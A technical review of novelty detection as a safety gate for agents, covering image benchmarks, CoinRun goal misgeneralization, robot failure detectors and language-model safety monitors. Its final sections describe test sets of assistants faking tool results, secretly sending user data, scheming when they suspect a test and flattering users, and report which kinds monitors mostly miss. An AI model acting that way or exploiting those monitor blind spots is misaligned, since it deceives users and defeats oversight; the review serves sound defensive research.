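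Given these results, part of the lead that Li and colleagues' oracle had over ordinary scores probably came from recognizing the dataset, since it was trained on half of a comparison and tested on more data from the same comparison. A gate for unknown kinds of novelty could not have that advantage. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also cites theorems showing that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs with guaranteed accuracy unless there are restrictions on how the familiar and new data relate to each other.

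Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. In 19 settings that included scanned documents and newsgroup posts, a classifier given labelled examples of the novel inputs reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. For posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.882, while the other detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

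Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can produce a terrible result. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as new, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

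### Doubt about the label is not novelty

Confidence scores have a different weakness, which is that they can be low for familiar images with several valid labels. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, each of which has its own ImageNet class. The network may split its probability among these classes, which lowers its confidence although nothing in the picture is new. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with several valid labels. When they compared these with ImageNet-OOD, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

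The opposite mistake, treating a new input as familiar, is more dangerous for a gate. A small network that had learned only cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks made similar errors. Several confidence scores did no better than chance at telling striped textures from ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, the top probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%, and three related scores had miss rates above 60%.

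Combining the two kinds of score has limited benefit. Li and colleagues found that adding a distance score to a confidence score improved results on Textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network represents an image of a dog with the features of a cat, the confidence score adds no information to separate the two, because the network computes its confidence from those same features.

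Low confidence can still be a useful warning that the agent is about to make a mistake. But a gate that uses it this way predicts errors rather than detecting new inputs, so it will stop the agent in familiar situations that are ambiguous.

### Outlier exposure, an extra class and ensembles

If the classifier's training is the problem, one remedy is to change it. In outlier exposure, engineers add a set of unrelated images and train the network to be unsure about them:

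loss = E[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E[CE(f(x′), u)]

Here x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and u is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from the target, and α sets how much weight the outliers get. Li and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. The network became better at detecting most sets of new objects, but not handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers. It also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar objects that looked different, for example due to noise or blur. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar loss in other detectors.

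Another option is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It learned to put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The extra class works when engineers can anticipate the new inputs, but in that case they could often add those inputs to the training data anyway.

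Ensembles seem more promising because they need no examples of novelty. Their total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. I measures the disagreement between the networks, or their epistemic uncertainty. When one network gives a 95% chance of a cat and another gives 5%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and about 0.71 bits of that is disagreement.

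Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about the model's parameters would remain and the disagreement would vanish, even though new kinds of input would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as they added training data.

The argument is less general than it sounds, because the experiment modeled uncertainty only in the network's last layer, which is linear, and enough data can determine a linear layer's parameters. For the coffee robot, no number of clear counters can determine whether breaking a vase is bad, so a set of models that covered the possible answers would never stop disagreeing about the vase. Such a set is hard to build in practice, since networks with the same data and design tend to arrive at similar answers.

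### The likelihood anomaly

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that generative models can assign higher likelihood to images from a foreign dataset than to images of the kind they were trained on. In the best-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, assigns higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers. Generative models had seemed promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they learn what familiar images look like and not just how the classes differ.

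*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) includes a table of earlier results. In it, likelihoods from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had an AUROC of 0.091 on this pair of datasets. This means that a house number was scored as more novel than a CIFAR-10 photograph in only about one comparison out of eleven. A common explanation, summarized in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, which are similar across datasets whatever the images show.

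Later methods mostly fixed this case. DiffPath, a diffusion-based detector from 2024, scored 0.910 on the same pair. But it scored only 0.590 when the new images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 in style but contains different classes.

Li and colleagues think there is a deeper problem, because a generative model of the familiar data supplies only part of what is needed to detect OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is its probability under the familiar data. The model supplies only p(x). In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and new inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs by their distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, with its mean far below 0, ranks larger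 inputs as more novel and gets about 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although new inputs are almost never near −2.

The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues deliberately made the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance fit the familiar data less well by replacing its covariance matrix, step by step, with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

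A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at recognizing iNaturalist images as new but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed noisy images of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. The model had generalized to textures, so its reconstruction error no longer indicated that they were new.

A likelihood can also be sensitive to the wrong distinctions. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will score almost any dog as far more novel than a cat. That score doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. Every new input differs from the training data in some way, so someone has to decide which differences count.

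### Large pretrained networks

Distance scores look much better when the features come from a large network that has learned from a broad range of images. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of vision models that learn from unlabelled images, and left the networks unchanged. They fitted a single Gaussian to the features of the familiar images without using class labels, so the method also suits agents. The AUROCs for three sizes of network were:

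| Familiar images | New images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. SSB-hard and NINCO contain new objects chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet classes. Even the small network separated obviously different images well, and a larger one did no better. On the harder sets, separation improved steadily with network size. The choice of score also mattered less with a larger network. On the two ImageNet comparisons, the average gap between Mahalanobis distance and a more elaborate diffusion-based score fell from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one.

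This is strong evidence that distance scores can work, but it is compatible with much of Li and colleagues' diagnosis. They blame classifiers that learn only what separates their own classes, and DINOv3 did not learn that way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got a similar result with the older DINOv2. Nearest-neighbour distance on its unmodified features had an average miss rate of 29.27% on four sets of new images, comparable to a more complex method. When they trained the network further on ImageNet's classes, detection got worse on three of the four sets. Teams that adapt a pretrained network to their robot's task may therefore want to keep an unmodified copy for the gate.

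Li and colleagues also tested the effect of scale, using twelve networks. For the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary score did worse than the oracle. AUROCs were much higher for networks whose pretraining included the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, but those networks had already seen the supposedly new objects.

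Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the gate is for. A robot's vision network that has seen thousands of vases can represent a vase well. If the robot itself has never worked near one, the gate can still treat the vase as new. This is an advantage, but the test then provides little evidence about objects that were also absent from the pretraining data.

New objects that closely resemble familiar ones remain hard even for the largest networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found such objects among the mislabeled photographs in ImageNet. One photograph labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Their annotators confirmed 655 photographs of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Most test sets come from other sources, so a detector may pick up on differences in how people collected the images. That clue is missing here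 because all the photographs went through the same collection process.

Every combination of network and detector missed at least 51% of these photographs. The best score missed 64.4% with a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 network and 80.2% with a ResNet-50. The people who labelled ImageNet had already got these images wrong, so they are harder to detect than most unfamiliar inputs a robot would meet. Still, a good average can hide much worse results on particular sets of images. For one leading network, the best miss rate was 3.8 times as high on these photographs as on NINCO.

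Outside photography, a network with suitable features may not exist. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance scores were the strongest of the four detector families, but their average AUROC was only 0.553, even when the best distance score was picked for each setting. Detectors trained with labels reached only 0.554, which suggests that the features contained little information about novelty.

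## How novelty scores perform in game-playing agents and robots

An agent's actions help determine what it sees next, and a warning is useful only if it comes before the harmful action. Tests on photographs don't cover either of these, but video games can, and an agent can fail thousands of times in a game without hurting anyone.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often ran past it to the wall at the end of the level, still jumping and dodging well. As with the vase, the agent could not learn from its training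 data which goal mattered, because reaching the wall and collecting the coin had always happened together. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

The agents made this mistake less often when more of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere, so a little variation can be enough. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, although it received no rewards there. Without rewards, such levels can reveal that the coin and the wall are separate things, but not which one the designers care about, so some assumption in the training algorithm must have determined which goal the agent learned.

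All these remedies depend on training levels in which the coin moves, but a gate is supposed to help with changes that nobody thought to include in training.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut describes experiments in which Czempin and colleagues (2026) gave the CoinRun agent a mentor. At each step, the agent either followed its trained policy or asked for help. Once it asked, the mentor played the rest of the level. (In a preliminary version from 2024, the agent got control back.) Czempin and colleagues varied how readily the agent asked under each method, then plotted the average return (points earned per level) against how often it asked.

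They compared the methods with an agent that asks at random at the start of a level. If it asks in a share p of the levels, its average return is:

R(p) = (1 − p) · R_agent + p · R_mentor

This is a straight line on the plot. For example, if the agent averages 8 points alone and the mentor averages 10, asking for help in half the levels, chosen at random, gives an average of 9. A novelty score is useful only if it raises the average above 9 with the same amount of help, by identifying the cases where the agent needs it.

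Neither ensembles nor Deep SVDD, which learns a sphere around familiar inputs, beat the line. Deep SVDD fell short whether it was applied to the game image or to the agent's internal features. The two best methods, MaxProb and Heuristic, were simpler. Under MaxProb, the agent asks for help when the probability of its preferred action falls below a threshold. Under Heuristic, it asks at every step with a fixed probability, q, regardless of what is happening in the game.

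Heuristic works because it acts as a rough timer. If the chance of asking for help at each step is q, the chance that it has asked by step n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, that chance is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that collects the coin quickly will often finish before it asks. An agent stuck at the wall without the coin will almost certainly get help, because a level can last 1,000 steps.

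Plaut points out that this only works because going to the wall does the agent no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, the mentor would often arrive too late, and Plaut suggests building that version of the game as a harder test. Similarly, a coffee robot that called for help after five minutes without making coffee might well have broken the vase in the first minute.

The differences between the methods were also small. The plot covers average returns of roughly 8.2 to 9.6. If a coin is worth 10 points, as in the original experiment, an agent with even the lowest of these returns collects the coin in about four out of five levels, presumably because the coin often lies on its way to the wall. Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best.

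Plaut hypothesizes that the standard detectors did so badly because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those in most research on OOD detection. This seems plausible for the detector that used the image, since the coin takes up few pixels and everything else looks normal. The detector that used the agent's features may have had another problem. The agent could reach the wall without responding to the coin, so its network may barely represent the coin. If all the ensemble's members learned to run to the right, they will agree with each other as they pass the coin.

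In CoinRun, ensembles have been more useful for predicting accidents than for preventing them. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied agents that performed perfectly in training but could fail dangerously in new levels. In simple grid worlds, they made catastrophes much rarer by averaging several models and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, but the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict whether one would happen within a few steps. An agent could use that prediction to decide when to call a person.

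These results are compatible because several agents that share the same wrong goal can still disagree about how to make a difficult jump, and that disagreement serves as a warning.

### Nineteen environments without a clear winner

CoinRun with a moved coin tests only one kind of change in one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader benchmark, YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control"), with 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The test tasks differ from the training tasks in, for example, maze size or block colour. The mentor is a program that does well on the test tasks, and the agent can hand control to it and take it back at any step.

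Each step under the mentor's control has a price:

r = R − α · R̄

R is the reward from the environment, R̄ is the mentor's average reward per step, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for getting help. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the mentor scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for several values of α because some mentors' time is more expensive than others'.

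The agent has to settle on a threshold before it has seen the test tasks or met the mentor. Danesh and colleagues therefore rehearse with what they have:

1. They train a weaker version of the agent on a small number of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest.
2. They run the weaker version on the full set of training tasks, with the original agent as its mentor.
3. They keep the threshold that earns the most reward in this rehearsal.

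This worked well, since choosing the threshold under the real test conditions would have improved the results only slightly in most environments. But the rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the test tasks, which nobody has for an unexpected change. The benchmark also excludes environments where Danesh and colleagues could not produce a suitably weak agent.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help, training more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in a rehearsal before the test, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's confidence in its next action did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a novelty detection method, in ten environments.

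The benchmark compared 23 methods, so even if several were good, each might rarely rank first. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated novelty detector among them, so the benchmark does not show how well nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance would have performed.

Some policies learned when to ask for help by practising on the test tasks with the mentor present. In ten environments, they did substantially better than the best practical method. Developers could not train policies this way for unknown situations, but the results show what is possible. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. The learned policies also usually did better (in 15 environments) with access to the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. A network trained only to act may not keep the information needed to decide when to ask.

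### Failure detectors for robots

Many robots learn by imitation, in which people demonstrate a task and a neural network learns to produce similar movements. Nearly all the demonstrations are successful, so a failed attempt should look unlike the training data. A novelty score might therefore detect failures without any examples of failure.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested this idea with a system called FAIL-Detect. Their most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. It works as follows:

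1. The network converts the current observation into a list of numbers, Z.
2. If the observation is familiar, Z looks like an ordinary sample of noise. If not, Z tends to lie unusually far from zero.
3. The novelty score is the squared length, ‖Z‖².
4. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and h_t is a margin.

The threshold changes over time because the score may normally be higher at some stages of a task, such as when the robot lets go of an object.

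Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. For example, a detector that caught 80% of failures and wrongly stopped 28% of successes would reach 76%. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, so a team that had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

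The alarms often came at sensible moments, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper. STAC, an existing method that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, generated 256 possible action sequences at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In simulation, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would already have finished.

The detectors had more trouble when conditions changed. In one test, the towel started out crumpled beside a blue spatula that had never appeared in training. In another, the robot had to clean up with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most methods flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. In some cases, they flagged almost every successful run.

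Xu and colleagues reply that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if the robot is handling glassware, but less so if someone just wants a towel folded. New thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions helped. However, collecting those runs means letting the robot work in exactly the situation that the gate is supposed to stop it in. (In simulation, raising the camera by 10 cm partway through a run did not require new thresholds.)

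A gate could reduce these false alarms by also checking whether the policy is uncertain about its next action. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a detector that combines the novelty of recent observations with uncertainty about the next actions and needs no examples of failure. In its tests, FIPER distinguished unfamiliar situations from actual failures, and predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. With such a detector, a robot facing a counter in a new colour could continue if the policy had little uncertainty about the next movement. But the detector could miss a failure if the policy was confident in a wrong movement, and the tests covered only policies trained for a single task.

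### When the whole task is new

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are meant to handle many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would therefore be wrong on 30–60% of attempts at new tasks, and would stop the robot from doing what it was built for.

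The detector in *SAFE* learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network examines the robot model's internal features at each step and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the sum of these numbers so far:

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), for all steps τ up to t

Here e_τ is the feature vector at step τ, g is the small network, and σ maps g's output to the range from 0 to 1. The method relies on the observation that failed runs of different tasks often end up in the same region of feature space. A robot that has just dropped a pot may have features similar to those of a robot that has missed a cup.

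The researchers trained the detectors on some tasks and tested them on new runs of those tasks and on tasks they had left out. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separated failed runs from successful ones, averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator:

| Score | Tasks used to train the detector | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle between features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
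| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, simple version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance did almost as well as SAFE, but its performance dropped much more on new ones. In one of the four settings, it fell from 0.88 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Each distance score was the distance from past successes minus the distance from past failures, so access to failed runs does not explain the difference. SAFE seems to have learned features of failure that carry over between tasks. However, other methods did slightly better than SAFE on new tasks in two of the four settings.

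Confidence in the next action worked fairly well in CoinRun but badly here. A score based on the least probable part of the robot's chosen action had an average AUROC of 0.56 on familiar tasks and 0.62 on new ones, in the two settings where the researchers could compute it.

SAFE was also tested on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three of which were left out of the detector's training. The simple version again did best. It raised alarms when the robot froze or an object slipped from its grip, and it added less than a millisecond of computation per step. However, the training data included 30 failures for each task, which is acceptable when a failure means a dropped cup but not when it means an injured person.

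### Which changes the scores catch

Nasvytis and colleagues separate faults that change what the agent observes from faults that change how the world responds to its actions. An early benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covered both kinds by altering the physics of some environments and corrupting the observations in others. They found that ensembles were the best of three methods at detecting the changes.

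The more recent *OOD-RL-Bench* shows how much detection performance depends on the type of fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through a 500-step flight. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights with each fault.

A spacecraft that has landed produces different readings from one in the air, so a novelty score may rise towards the end of a normal flight. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, one detector achieved an AUROC of 0.812 although nothing was wrong. To remove this effect, they compared each faulty flight with a normal flight at the same time steps. That detector's average AUROC on real faults then fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

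For each fault, the table shows the detector with the best AUROC. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raises an alarm at its own preset threshold. A delay of 334 means it never raised one.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
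| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine control that sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements larger than normal | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
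| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

When faults made the readings look strange, the detectors caught them almost perfectly and almost at once. They did much worse when readings were delayed, because each delayed reading had been normal a few steps earlier. The hardest fault to detect appeared only after one particular action, so most of the flight data could look normal.

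No detector was best for all nine faults. Statistics computed over several steps worked best for noisy, missing and shuffled readings. An ensemble that predicted the next state worked best for altered movements and delayed readings. Mahalanobis distance detected the sudden shift immediately, but its average AUROC across the nine faults was only 0.649.

The predicting ensemble was also better at detecting large changes than small ones. Its AUROC was 0.927 when all movements were 2.2 times as large as normal, but 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal.

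The long delays were partly due to the thresholds. The predicting ensemble raised an alarm only if its score exceeded the highest value it had reached on a set of normal flights, so even fairly unusual scores did not trigger it. For the enlarged movements, the detector based on statistics over several steps had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised its alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, which would make it the better choice for a spacecraft about to crash.

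These results come from one simple game in which the agent receives eight numbers instead of an image, so the exact figures may not carry over to robots. The pattern still helps explain CoinRun, where moving the coin changes only the layout of the level, not the sensors or the physics. A model that predicts the next image could be right at every step while the agent runs past the coin, because the coin stays where it is and the agent moves as expected.

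How good a detector appears also depends on what counts as OOD. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared detectors under several definitions of an unknown event and found that standard tests can lead to misleading conclusions about safety. Their experiments also showed how hard it is to tell harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. In the spacecraft benchmark, a detector gets credit for noticing a 15% change in movement whether or not the agent could still have landed safely.

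## Novelty detection and quitting in language models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, then post-train it on much smaller sets of examples to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. Plaut notes that developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a conversation is unlike anything in that data.

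For language models, "unlike the training data" must therefore usually mean unlike the post-training data, which is a narrower kind of novelty. The safety examples may contain no assistant that lies about a failed command, even though the pretraining data probably contains many stories about liars.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that safety classifiers learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training. If so, a classifier can fail on a kind of misbehaviour missing from its safety examples, even if the subject came up often in pretraining.

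### Seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of training

Existing safety classifiers have already learned from large collections of known failures. To test them on something new, researchers would have to discover several new kinds of misbehaviour, and developers would soon add those to the next training set. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on data that excluded seven known kinds. They named the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. (The materials benchmark mentioned earlier has the same name but is unrelated.)

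The safety training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The seven test sets contain:

- **Jailbreaks:** prompts that get around a model's safety training.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists, or that a failed call to a tool succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant does something like sending the user's data to a third party and conceals it.
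- **Insecure code:** the assistant answers programming requests with code that has security holes.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and changes its behaviour to serve a long-term malicious plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant reinforces the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly tries to direct what the user does.

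The prompts are unusual in the first four sets. In the other three, the prompts resemble those in training and only the assistant's response is new. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the training data for each kind of misbehaviour. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were wrong.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested four ways to make it more sensitive to unfamiliar conversations:

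1. An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores.
2. Perplexity, measured by a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.
3. Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, measured in the guard model's last layer.
4. A model trained only to follow instructions, which rates how well the conversation fits a set of written principles and how certain it is of that rating.

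They combined the guard model with a detector by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is the largest value that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The threshold for S is set so that only 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it. Neither setting depends on the seven held-out sets, so the test resembles the situation of a developer who does not know what will go wrong.

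### What the monitors caught

The table gives the percentage of conversations that each monitor flagged, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model. The last row gives the false alarm rate on 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
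| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
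| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

The guard model caught about 90% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of only 31% of the new kinds. Adding both detectors raised the average for new kinds to about 39%. (Feng and colleagues report a rise from 39% to 45%, but their average also includes the familiar kinds.) Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. Every monitor missed nearly all of the insecure code and the deception about tools.

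The Swahili results are the clearest evidence against using distance alone as a gate. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the harmless translations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Changing the language moved the conversation much further from the training data than changing from honest to harmful behaviour did. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6% and average recall did not change. However, this fix requires someone to identify the harmless novelty first.

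Perplexity looks like a better compromise in this test. It provided more than half of the combined monitor's improvement in recall and flagged about one in nine Swahili conversations. However, Swahili is the only harmless novelty in the benchmark. The benchmark has no matching set of honest conversations about failed tools, for example, so the results cannot show whether a monitor that flags dishonest ones is responding to the dishonesty or just to the unusual subject.

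### Why some failures were nearly invisible

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a short lie barely affects it. For example, a hypothetical 200-token conversation with an average negative log probability of 1 per token has a perplexity of about 2.7. If a false claim raises ten of those values to 5, the average becomes 1.2 and the perplexity 3.3. If flattery raises 100 of them to 3, the average becomes 2 and the perplexity 7.4. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in their examples. Sycophantic responses contained many surprising tokens, but there were very few in a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator.

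Distance has a different weakness, because it can miss new conversations that lie close to familiar ones. Feng and colleagues plotted the features of one guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance score brought the largest relative improvement on test sets far from this line, such as insecure code, although recall there remained very low. Many other new conversations lay close to the familiar ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had lost distinctions that did not matter in training. Li and colleagues described the same weakness in image classifiers.

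Distance in the guard model's features raised average recall on the new kinds to 38.1%, compared with at most 32.7% using the original model's features. The image experiments had also suggested the opposite choice, keeping an unmodified copy of the pretrained network for the gate. The guard model's features probably worked better because it had trained on safety labels, so they contained more information about the differences that mattered.

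The other two detectors did worse. The five guard models in the ensemble gave very similar scores and together caught 29.5% of the new failures, slightly less than a single guard model. The instruction-following model rated some familiar safe conversations so low that the threshold had to be very strict. Its ratings alone caught 13.6% of the new failures with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and none with the five other models Feng and colleagues tried. Its stated uncertainty was more useful when added to the guard model, where it raised average recall on the new kinds of failure to 34.0%, with a false alarm rate of only 1.1% on Swahili.

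### A larger classifier or broader training data

Feng and colleagues report that adding novelty detection can improve recall more than using a guard model 20 times as large. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 21.5% of the new failures on average, or 29.9% with both detectors. One with 32 billion parameters caught 28.5% on its own.

The result did not hold for the Gemma family. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma guard model reached 27.4% with both detectors, while the 27-billion-parameter one reached 32.9% without them, even though Feng and colleagues suspect that its training settings were poor. Adding novelty detection is still attractive because it improved the guard model at every size they tested. Mahalanobis distance also takes little extra computation, since it uses features that the guard model has already computed.

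A guard model might generalize to new failures if it trained on enough different kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven held-out sets to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six separate guard models, each with one of those extra sets, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. This comparison helps show whether a gain comes from the diversity of the training data or from one added set being similar to the seventh.

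With the smallest Gemma model, diverse training helped greatly on scheming, where the single model caught 70.2% and the six separate models together caught 36.1%. On jailbreaks and sycophancy, the single model did slightly worse than the six, though the comparison somewhat favours the six because each is allowed its own false alarms. Broader training can therefore help with failures nobody anticipated, but a developer cannot tell in advance which ones.

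### Whether answer probabilities predict mistakes

A gate can also estimate whether the model is likely to be wrong, without measuring how familiar the input is. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes a household agent told to put a bar of soap in a cabinet. If the agent mistakenly reaches for a soap bottle but has only 10% confidence in that action, it can ask the user before going ahead. This works only if the agent tends to have low confidence when it is wrong.

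Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, giving 15 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letter of its chosen answer, then examined whether those probabilities were calibrated and whether they predicted correctness.

The models' probabilities were not calibrated. If they had been, answers given a probability of 80%, for example, would have been correct 80% of the time. Most models gave probabilities above 95% even to groups of answers in which only 60% were correct. More accurate models were no better calibrated.

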